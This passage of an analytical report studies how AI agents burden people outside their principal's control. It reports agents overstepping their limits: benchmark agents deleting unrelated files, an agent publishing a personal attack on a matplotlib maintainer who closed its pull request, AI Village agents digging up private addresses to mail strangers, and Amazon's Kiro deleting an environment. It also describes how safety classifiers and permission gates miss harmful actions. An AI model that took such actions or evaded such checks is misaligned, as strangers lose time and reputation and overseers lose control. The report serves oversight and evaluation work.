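Anthropic tested its own product and chose which comparisons to publish, though outside firms did part of the work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs tested defences against prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without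 auto mode, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

### What "0.8% irreversible" measures

Anthropic's study from February 2026 covers a wider range of agents. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service other companies use to build on its models, and had Claude judge each one. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

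The other 99.2% of calls includes actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, but also reversible changes that may have taken up other people's time, so this figure doesn't show that agents rarely affect outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels classify 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible. Both figures can be right, because the 21% is a share of the tools an agent could use, not of the calls agents made.

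Counting calls also gives more weight to jobs with many calls, as Anthropic acknowledges. If an agent makes 99 file edits and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, although the email is the only action the customer notices. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't link separate calls into one job, so it can't see when an agent moves a meeting and then moves it back, or repeats the same mistake fifty times.

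Claude also rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Calls that automatically sent meeting reminders to participants had an average risk of 1.7 and were among the most autonomous in the sample. The low score is fair as a measure of serious harm, but it would still be low if a wrong reminder sent eight people to the wrong room, and it would not rise much if this happened every week.

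The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats the estimate as an upper bound. But some of Anthropic's customers may review actions later in ways that Anthropic can't see. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). The person involved is usually the user or someone who works for the operator, not the customer who receives the email.

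None of Anthropic's figures, from this study or the later ones, counts the time that affected parties lose.

### Independent studies of people supervising agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

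The higher rate does not contradict the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which contained something to object to. They also judged whether an action was wanted, not whether it was dangerous. The comparison suggests people can review an agent's actions fairly well when the prompts are few and clear, although neither study varied those features separately.

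Yan's results for individual actions are more relevant to costs that fall on other people.

| Unrequested action | Who would mainly bear the cost | Approved, when every action needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | Airport staff | 30 of 34 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | The user | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | The user | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | The user | 12 of 34 |
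| Read private messages | The user and the people who wrote to them | 12 of 34 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | The user | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | The user | 7 of 34 |

The call was the only action that mainly took up a stranger's time, and participants approved it more than twice as often as any other. The economic argument predicts this for people who consider only their own losses. But this is a single action, and it may have seemed more useful than the others, or harmless. A better test would keep the benefit to the user the same and vary how much of other people's time the action takes.

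In a second version of the study, a model let 8 of the actions run and sent the other 10, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant for approval. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who were asked about all 18 actions, so there is no sign that fewer prompts made them more careful. An accurate check does little for outsiders if the decision then goes to someone with no reason to refuse.

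Each member of a third group wrote four rules in advance, covering spending, sending, deletion and private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, yet felt as much in control as the other participants.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied code review rather than permission prompts. They had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some defects caused a visible test failure, while others passed the tests. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the tests (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

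A visible failure helped programmers catch silent defects only briefly. They caught half of the defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits Anthropic's finding that attention fades over a run of routine prompts, though 11 tasks are too few to give a reliable rate. Careful checking also took time. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

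In Dissanayake and colleagues' small sample, Python skill was associated with catching silent defects, but experience with agents was not. This gives some reason to doubt that people with more experience using agents supervise them better, although Anthropic's experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned what to look for.

### Independent tests of automated checks

The classifier also does worse when the danger is less obvious. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests where the user's aim was clear but the target or the extent of the possible damage was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 37% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Even among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70%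 of those it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task, and do not claim the two figures conflict. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the pattern still matters for affected parties, because instructions are often ambiguous in the same way about whether the agent may impose costs on them. "Tidy up my calendar" makes the user's aim clear but leaves open whether the agent may move other people's meetings.

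A check can also miss harm that is not apparent from a command's text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy and records what changes before deciding whether to keep the result.

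Researchers compared Caper with auto mode on 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool damages a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode's classifier and in 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The researchers used another company's model as the classifier, so the results are not for the product Anthropic ships. But the classifier's weakness comes mainly from the information it receives, and a better model would still have to guess what a hidden script does.

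Wu and colleagues also tested a system that lets the command run, shows the agent what changed, and relies on the agent to undo any damage. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. Checking the effects before keeping them worked clearly better than relying on the agent to undo the damage afterwards.

Caper could not do the same for the moved meeting. It cuts off the network while a command runs, because nobody can roll back a message once it leaves the isolated copy. It can record that the agent tried to contact a calendar service, but it can't show how eight people would respond.

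### Benchmarks that score unrequested changes

Most of these tests measure whether a check stops a bad action, but other benchmarks measure how often agents take unrequested actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and recorded whether they also did things nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1% of the matched scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. A benchmark that spells out the limits may make agents look more careful than they are in ordinary use, where few users write such a statement.

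*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Agents that act freely by default overstepped considerably more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar overall rate, with about one in five harmless tasks leading to an unauthorised action. It also notes that ordinary benchmarks count a task as a success even if the agent did something unauthorised along the way.

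These rates fit Anthropic's account of agents that take more initiative than their users intended. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the rates are not estimates of how often it happens in everyday work. They also measure whether the user authorised an action, not who is burdened by it. An agent counts as overstepping if it deletes its user's spare file without permission, but not if it moves eight people's meeting at its user's request.

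AppWorld, an earlier benchmark built around simulated everyday apps, can fail an agent for collateral damage, meaning changes that the task did not call for. This comes closer to protecting other people, but any check that compares only the data before and after a task would pass an agent that moved the meeting and then moved it back. To detect the lost 40 minutes, a benchmark would also have to record the notices sent in between and simulate the people who act on them.

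## Records and surveys of the review work that coding agents create

Closing a pull request takes a second, but somebody usually has to read it first. Pull requests are the best-measured case of a reversible action that takes up other people's time, because they leave a much better record than a moved meeting does. GitHub stores when someone opened each one, what reviewers wrote, who closed it and whether the code was merged, and in public projects most of that record stays visible.

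According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests on the site in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. GitHub adds that reviewing one still takes a person about as long as it ever did. The count includes pull requests made without AI and leaves out those that maintainers turned down, so it doesn't show how much of the extra review work is due to agents.

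### Whose pull requests the studies count

A coding agent may open a pull request from its own account. A person may also submit an agent's code under their own name, or write most of the code and ask an AI tool for help with the rest. The last two cases can look identical on GitHub, and the studies differ in which of the three they cover.

- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, come closest to isolating agents. They count a commit (a saved set of changes) as an agent's work if the author's name, email address or signature identifies a coding agent. AI-written code that people pasted in without saying so counts as human.
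- Raskin and colleagues rely on maintainers' opinion that a pull request is AI slop. Their sample mixes agents with people who used AI, and probably includes some beginners who used none.
- Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, do not observe AI use at all. They removed accounts whose names mark them as bots and measured what changed in 2025, when AI coding tools became routine. An agent that works through a person's account stays in their data.
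- Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, separate human accounts from bot accounts. Most of their bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a software library when a new version comes out. AI agents' accounts opened only 1.7% of the pull requests.
- Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked reviewers about pull requests that seemed to them to be largely AI-produced, with or without a person supervising.

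A reviewer loses the same time whether an agent opens a pull request or a person pastes in the agent's code. The difference matters more to an operator, whose permission rules can prevent only the first.

### What happens to pull requests that maintainers call slop

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop", "AI spam" or a similar term. One of the researchers removed 173 false matches, leaving 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors across 76 projects. The monthly count rose steeply during 2026, then levelled off at between 327 and 342 from May to July.

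Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. Among the closed pull requests for which GitHub shows who closed them, maintainers closed 90.0%, bots 5.9% and submitters 4.1%. Submitters in this sample therefore seldom closed their own pull requests, although an operator might let an agent open them freely on the grounds that it can always close them again. The sample somewhat understates how often submitters do this, because a pull request withdrawn within minutes would rarely have received a label.

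The unmerged pull requests stayed open for 3.25 days on average, but the median was about six hours, since a few slow cases pull up the average. Neither figure measures how much work reviewers did, because a pull request may wait six hours for a one-minute glance, or someone may spend an hour on it soon after it arrives. Comment counts are a little more informative. People other than the author left a median of one comment on each pull request, so most did not lead to long discussions.

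The typical pull request from a coding agent changed two files and added 33 lines. Raskin and colleagues compare these pull requests with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which the median number of files was also two and about 85% were merged. A maintainer therefore cannot identify bad pull requests by size and has to look at what each change does.

The amount of review a pull request needs depends on what is wrong with it. The researchers read the discussions and sorted maintainers' reasons into categories, and one pull request could fall into several.

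| Maintainers' reason | Pull requests | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | Sometimes a glance at the description, sometimes a guess |
| Changes make no sense | 122 | Reading the code |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | An impression |
| No value to the project | 92 | Knowing what the project needs |
| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 | Knowing what else is in the queue |
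| No sufficient evidence of testing | 67 | Reading the description and tests |
| Does not fix the underlying problem | 64 | Understanding the problem |
| Fails to build | 42 | Often an automated check |

The last column is an interpretation and does not come from the study. Maintainers gave no reason for another 439. Fatigue is one possible explanation, but some projects may have a policy of not replying, and 339 of the 439 came from two projects.

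As with the repeated bug reports on the Linux kernel's security list, checking that each change is correct would not stop the duplicates.

These counts are a lower bound on the number of pull requests that maintainers regarded as slop. They omit pull requests that maintainers closed without renaming or labelling, and seven that the search found disappeared from GitHub before the researchers read them. Maintainers may also have blamed AI for ordinary beginners' mistakes. Only about 14% of the contributors disclosed AI use at the outset, but only 4% protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their work.

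The flagged pull requests were also spread very unevenly across projects. The AI library Transformers received 454 and Click, a tool for building command-line programs, received 291, together about 42% of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five. Raskin and colleagues conclude that the disruption across open source as a whole may be less severe than it seems to the most affected maintainers, who nonetheless have good reason to feel overwhelmed.

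Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts from 15 discussion threads on Reddit and Hacker News and sorted them into three clusters: friction in review, falling quality, and the wider forces behind these problems and their consequences. The posts show what reviewers object to, but not how much time they lose.

### More pull requests, and a smaller share accepted

Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure in project records, without relying on labels. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 widely used projects, covering January 2023 to December 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of the first two years and used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. Their estimate of the effect is the difference between the forecast and the actual figures.

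| Contributors | Pull requests per week, compared with the forecast | Share merged, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.80% more (about 520) | 1.06% lower |
| Recurring | 6.91% more (about 497) | 3.45% lower |
| One-time | 5.84% more (about 25) | 18.18% lower |

The percentages in the last column are relative. For one-time contributors, people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue, the fall of 18.18% is about 9 percentage points. This implies that maintainers merged about 40% of these pull requests, when they would otherwise have merged roughly half. They now have to read about two and a half for each one they accept, instead of about two.

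This is the study's most striking result, but it concerns a small part of the workload. The published estimates imply that one-time contributors sent about one in eighteen pull requests, and that the number of their pull requests that failed rose by about 50 a week across all 294 projects. Nearly all the extra volume came from people who contribute repeatedly. Many complaints about AI contributions are about strangers who submit once and vanish, but limits aimed only at them would leave most of the increase in place.

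The exact sizes are uncertain. Afroz and colleagues estimated each row separately, and the overall fall in the share merged is smaller than the fall in either group, which is hard to explain when the mix of contributors barely changed. The method also attributes to AI the effects of anything else that happened in 2025, such as GitHub's general growth. When the researchers ran the same test with a false starting date of January 2024, they found no effect on pull requests, which is reassuring. They did find effects on issues (bug reports and feature requests), so the study's results on issues are much weaker.

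Nobody in this study recorded how long reviews took. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent close to ten minutes when they caught an agent's mistake. At ten minutes each, the 520 extra pull requests would take about 87 hours a week, or 18 minutes per project. Most volunteers could absorb that, but the increase is not spread evenly. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, went from an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. At the same rate, the additional 181 would take 30 hours a week, most of one person's job. Kibana's increase may not all be due to AI, and a company that pays its reviewers can decide whether the extra code is worth their time. A volunteer project with the same increase would have no payroll record of those hours.

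The same figures suggest a benefit. If volume was 6.8% above the forecast and the share merged was only 1% below it, maintainers accepted nearly 6% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Calculating from the two groups separately gives an increase closer to 3%. Either way, the projects and their users probably received more accepted changes, though the projects also had more pull requests to review.

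### Longer reviews, and repairs after merging

AI-written code may also need more attention per pull request. Zhong and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Rounds vary in length, so review time may not have risen by the same percentage. Reviewers might also have gone through more rounds because they distrust AI-generated code and look harder at it, and some of those rounds will have improved the result.

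Duma and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does take place. Skipping a review saves the reviewer time, but somebody may have to spend that time later.

Xia and Miller followed code after it was merged in 182 projects where agents had been active for at least three months. They tracked every line that agents and people added between May 2025 and May 2026, recorded whether a later commit changed or removed it, and sorted those later commits by purpose.

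Overall, agents' lines were not significantly more likely than people's to need later changes. The estimate was 11% higher, but the data were compatible with anything from 15% lower to 45% higher. However, agents' lines received corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at a rate 46% to 49% higher than people's, depending on the statistical model. The absolute gap was modest. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

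Agents made almost half of those bug fixes to agents' code, and people made the rest. When the agent-written share of the code was 10 percentage points higher in one month, the odds that a given human commit in the next month was a correction were about 9% higher. This comparison across months and projects does not prove that the agents' code caused the extra fixes, because a team in a hurry might adopt agents and also make more mistakes of its own.

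A count of reverts would include very little of this work. The rate of reverts did not differ significantly between agents' and people's code, partly because reverts were too rare for a precise estimate. Maintainers mostly left the merged code in place and repaired it. A low revert rate is therefore weak evidence that agents' contributions put no burden on other people.

Projects varied a great deal, and Xia and Miller tested six characteristics that might explain why, using the 177 of 182 projects that had enough data. Only one had a statistically significant effect. For every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, its agents' code needed about 6% more later maintenance relative to its human code. This result is only just significant, and the six characteristics together explain about 6% of the variation between projects. The result is consistent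 with the idea that time saved by skipping review is later spent on repairs, but it is too weak to establish it.

### An automated reviewer that brought in more work

If human attention limits how much code can be reviewed, an AI reviewer seems like an obvious remedy. GitHub released Copilot Reviewer as a public preview in February 2025. It reads a pull request, comments on particular lines and suggests changes, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge.

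Xu and colleagues treated the release as a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange but could analyse much like an experiment. They followed maintainers of 3,937 projects written mainly in Python from March 2024 to February 2026. In that time, 689 maintainers began working with Copilot Reviewer, at different dates, and 1,902 never did. The researchers compared how each maintainer's work changed after adoption with how it changed over the same months for maintainers who had not adopted it.

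After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14% more review comments. Pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. The increase from people came mostly in the first month and later became a decline, while the increase from bots continued. People also began to send smaller changes, with about 14% fewer added lines.

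At any given moment, a person's pull request was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while a bot's was 21.5% less likely. The advantage from Copilot shrank as pull requests got larger, so it helped least with the ones that take people longest to read.

One explanation is that contributors send more work when they expect quick feedback, so the tool makes each review easier but also increases the number of reviews. If so, a better automated check might not protect the people downstream as operators hope. But maintainers chose when to switch the tool on, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period, which would produce the same pattern. In one of the study's robustness checks, the margin of error printed for human pull requests is larger than the estimated increase. It is also unclear whether the comment count excludes Copilot's comments. The study measures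 comments and merges but not time spent, so a maintainer could have handled 10% more pull requests in less time than before. Most of the bots in the study are rule-based, so its results for bots may not apply to coding agents.

### Contributions that maintainers wanted

Studies of slop select for failures, so they don't represent agents' pull requests in general. Watanabe and colleagues, cited by Xia and Miller, found that more than 80% of the Claude Code pull requests in their sample were eventually merged, and that fewer than half needed further revision by a person. The merged pull requests also took up reviewers' time, but the reviewers, unlike the attendees of the moved meeting, got something they judged worth having.

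Some of the flagged pull requests were still useful. Raskin and colleagues found 12 that maintainers closed because another pull request had replaced them, usually after somebody saw a good idea in the original and reworked it.

An accepted contribution may still not have been worth the work of reviewing it. A maintainer who has spent an hour on a pull request will sensibly merge it if the code has any value, but might have preferred never to receive it. Benefits can also fade. Xia and Miller describe a study of 807 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which development sped up only for a while, but the increase in complexity and in automated quality warnings lasted.

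Merge rates also don't show who benefits from a useful contribution and who has to review and maintain it. The contributor gets the fix they needed or a line on their CV, and users get better software. The maintainer gets some of that benefit if they use the software, but they do all of the reviewing and may have to maintain the code for years.

### What reviewers want before they start reading

The records cannot show why a reviewer sets one pull request aside and spends an hour on another. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience, from 31 countries. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were AI-written. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 61% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, though only 26% considered them a major one. The researchers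 recruited respondents through public email addresses and LinkedIn, so people with strong feelings about the subject may be over-represented.

In one set of questions, respondents said how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the project's automated tests.

| Type of change | Likely or very likely to accept, written by a person | Likely or very likely to accept, AI-written |
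|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop is for reorganised code. Such a change is meant to leave the code's behaviour the same, but tests can check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Reviewers seem more willing to take a person's word than an AI's that the rest is unchanged. The differences are probably too large, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and mentioned human explanation. Rahman and colleagues treat them as upper limits.

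Few respondents rejected AI-written work outright. When asked which stricter conditions they apply before starting a review, 66.5% said the tests must pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About 19% said they use the same criteria whoever wrote the code. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague, generic description that seemed AI-written (64.9%), followed by missing tests and very large changes that nobody had split up (51.0% each).

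In these cases, reviewers find three things missing. The *rationale* is why the project needs the change and why the author chose this way of making it. Reviewers could often infer some of this from human-written code, but several said they cannot do so with AI-generated code. *Validation* is evidence that someone has checked the change in ways the automated tests do not, for example by running it, trying unusual inputs or measuring its speed. AI-written tests do not always help, because they may only confirm what the code already does. *Ownership* means that an identifiable person understands the change, will answer questions about it and will maintain it after it is merged.

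Rahman and colleagues call the resulting burden *reviewability debt*. It passes to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its intent, scope, validation or ownership unresolved. The name recalls technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that make code harder to change months or years later. Reviewability debt affects reviewers immediately, because they have to work out what the change is for and test it themselves. If someone then closes the pull request, reviewers don't get that time back, though the submitter could have spared them by doing the work first. One respondent described a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour" as unfair.

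The idea of reviewability debt is useful because it separates the work of reviewing a contribution from the contribution's correctness. Even a correct change can carry a large debt, while an unfinished one can carry very little if its author clearly explains what is missing. Reviewability debt is still only a concept, and nobody has measured it in hours.

Respondents valued signs of effort that are hard to fake. When asked about a newcomer's AI-written pull request, 82.4% said a professional response to their first comments would influence them highly or extremely, and 81.2% said the same of real evidence of testing, compared with only 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. Responses to comments may not stay hard to fake, since an agent can reply promptly and politely, and a reviewer may not be able to tell that no person has understood the comments.

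When the researchers asked for one rule that would help, 171 people gave usable answers, and some proposed more than one.

- 36.8% wanted the project to say which uses of AI it accepts.
- 33.3% wanted evidence suited to the change, such as a trial run and a recovery plan for a change to a database, or screenshots for a change to what users see.
- 17.5% wanted control over volume, for instance a cap on how many AI-written pull requests one person may have open.
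- 15.2% wanted risky changes to go to someone responsible for that area.
- 14.0% wanted smaller, more focused changes.

Most of these measures would make the submitter do more before a reviewer starts, which moves part of the work back to the person who gains from the contribution. An operator could build several of them into its agent without waiting for projects to require them.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 possible responses to AI contributions in their own projects. They had drawn up the list from interviews with 11 maintainers. The most popular responses were stricter automated tests (73% likely or very likely) and closing submissions unread if they showed obvious warning signs (71%), followed by asking contributors to show that they understand their own code (67%). Using AI reviewers as a first filter had 48% support,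 and bringing in more people to help sort submissions had the least, at 34%.

The preference makes sense for people who are short of time, because the first two responses take almost no time and the last requires more volunteers. But the two surveys recorded intentions, and neither tested whether any of these measures reduces the hours maintainers spend.

Closing pull requests unread can also harm newcomers. A beginner's first attempt often has the same faults as careless AI output, such as a thin description and missing tests. Maintainers and mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues said they had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers or had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Others missed being able to tell what a newcomer had not understood from their mistakes, which AI tools now smooth over. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, some reviewers said they no longer write long,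 educational comments on work that looks like unedited AI output. Newcomers who wrote their code without using an agent may therefore have their pull requests closed without the advice they would once have received.

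## Case reports of actions that were undone or withdrawn after others had paid

Project records show how many pull requests maintainers close but rarely what happened to a particular maintainer afterwards, which case reports can describe. Case reports can also establish that an action burdened an outsider even though someone undid it, and often which permission allowed it. They don't show how often this happens, because people write about strange or infuriating incidents rather than those that take a few minutes to deal with.

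In three incidents from late 2025 and early 2026, somebody withdrew or repaired what an agent had done, or judged it harmless, but people other than the agent's principal may still have lost something. One of the three fits this pattern only loosely. A fourth incident, at Replit, is a useful contrast because the principal bore most of the loss.

### The matplotlib pull request

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers were receiving so many poor AI-written contributions that they began to require that any new code involve a person who could show they understood it. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it under that rule, a decision he calls routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent then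 researched his past contributions and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its operator, who was also its principal, later came forward anonymously and said the agent could, without asking, look for bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests, reply to comments and keep a blog. When the agent mentioned a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not read the attack before the agent published it.

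Each of these permissions looks safe if the only test is whether someone can undo the action. A maintainer can close a pull request, and a blog's owner can delete a post. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that permission systems check single operations, while the harm comes from the combined effect of a series of them. That fits this case, where the operator had allowed blogging and commenting in general but never had to decide whether the agent could use them to attack a named person.

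Closing the pull request left matplotlib's code exactly as it had been. In *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), a second post under the agent's account name, the agent planned to monitor whether Shambaugh "doubles down". It later apologised and, in a passage that the blogger DeepakNess quotes, promised to get better at reading projects' policies before contributing, but the attack stayed online.

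Shambaugh bore most of what was left over:

- He spent hours that same day writing a reply, hoping to get his own account out before the agent's version spread.
- About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to its post directly. This is his own impression, not a survey.
- The news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. As 404 Media reported, Ars Technica withdrew the article, but by then people had read it.

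Before the agent arrived, he had also written up the problem, described the solution and measured the gain so that a beginner could have an easy first contribution. This took longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have merged it from a beginner either.

Nearly all of this burden came from the post rather than the pull request, so the case is poor evidence of how much a closed pull request burdens a maintainer. It is better evidence that an agent may react when someone else undoes its work, a risk that definitions of reversibility leave out. An operator who lets an agent open pull requests because maintainers can always close them should also decide what the agent may do after they close one.

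People disagree about how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes activity logs that show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack 8 hours in. Gizmodo thought the evidence pointed to someone directing the agent. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that a person could also easily have told it to. Shambaugh's loss is the same either way, but the remedy depends on who was responsible, because an approval prompt might have stopped an agent that nobody was watching but not an operator who wanted the attack.

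Deleting everything would also have caused a problem, because it would have removed the public record of what had happened. Shambaugh wanted that record, so he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account.

### Thank-you emails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of AI agents their own computers and email accounts. On 22 December 2025, its staff asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act counted only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The request did not prohibit writing to strangers.

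AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. An AI model wrote the account, which may contain errors. The agents carefully checked that each message appeared in the "sent" folder, but they rarely had any sign that the recipient was pleased. The only confirmed positive response the account mentions came from someone who runs a chair-caning business.

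One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how it was sent. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals an author's email even if their profile hides it. It sent the message about six minutes after reporting that it had the address. Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Two other well-known programmers complained directly to the agents: Guido van Rossum, who replied only "Stop," and Dan Abramov.

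This is a boundary case because nobody can recall an email once it has arrived, so the agents could only stop sending more. It belongs here because the operator judged the emails close to harmless. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that he expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal", although people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted.

He was probably right about the time. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost five hours in total. But a small loss per person can still justify asking first. Suppose an approval prompt takes 15 seconds and an unwelcome email takes one minute of its recipient's time. By the ask-first rule, a prompt is then worthwhile if more than a quarter of the emails are unwelcome and the approver always catches them. These estimates count only time, so they leave out Pike's anger, which is a separate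 harm.

The team had had an earlier warning, which it described in a blog post of November 2025. Some of its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, but many never reached their intended recipients because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Binksmith said that, in retrospect, the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions when the agents began emailing organisations. Willison thought the blog post was wrong to focus on errors, because the real problem was sending strangers unsolicited email without human review. Even an accurate thank-you note takes up its recipient's time, as do a calendar agent's correct moves.

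Other operators have since let agents do similar things. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces a message from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. According to the message, the agent's operator had set three rules: not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to claim to be human. These rules guard against deception but don't limit how many strangers the agent may write to.

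### The AWS outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down for about 13 hours. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, anonymous Amazon employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software runs.

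Under that plan, the tool would also rebuild the environment, which should have put everything back as it was. As with the gate in the corridor, the effect on anyone waiting depended on how long the service was unavailable.

Amazon rejects this account of the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which a person or program acts), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

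The employees may be right about what Kiro did, and Amazon may be right about why it was able to, since a tool can delete an environment only if its role allows that. Both sides have an interest in the story. Amazon sells Kiro, and outsiders can't check what the anonymous employees say. Under either account, anyone writing a permission rule would want to know why the role had so much access.

The evidence that outsiders lost anything is weak. No customer losses are documented, and customers who couldn't see their spending one day could usually see it the next. The absence of inquiries may mean that hardly anyone noticed, or that a few hundred people tried the page, gave up and came back later. The most certain burden is the work done by Amazon's own engineers, whose employer chose to use the tool.

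Amazon published a second correction in March 2026, about outages on its shopping site. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI did not cause it. The company blames a user error, which its systems allowed to have a wider effect than it should have. The correction gives too little detail about what any agent did, or who bore the losses, for the incident to count as a fourth case.

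### Replit, where the user bore the cost

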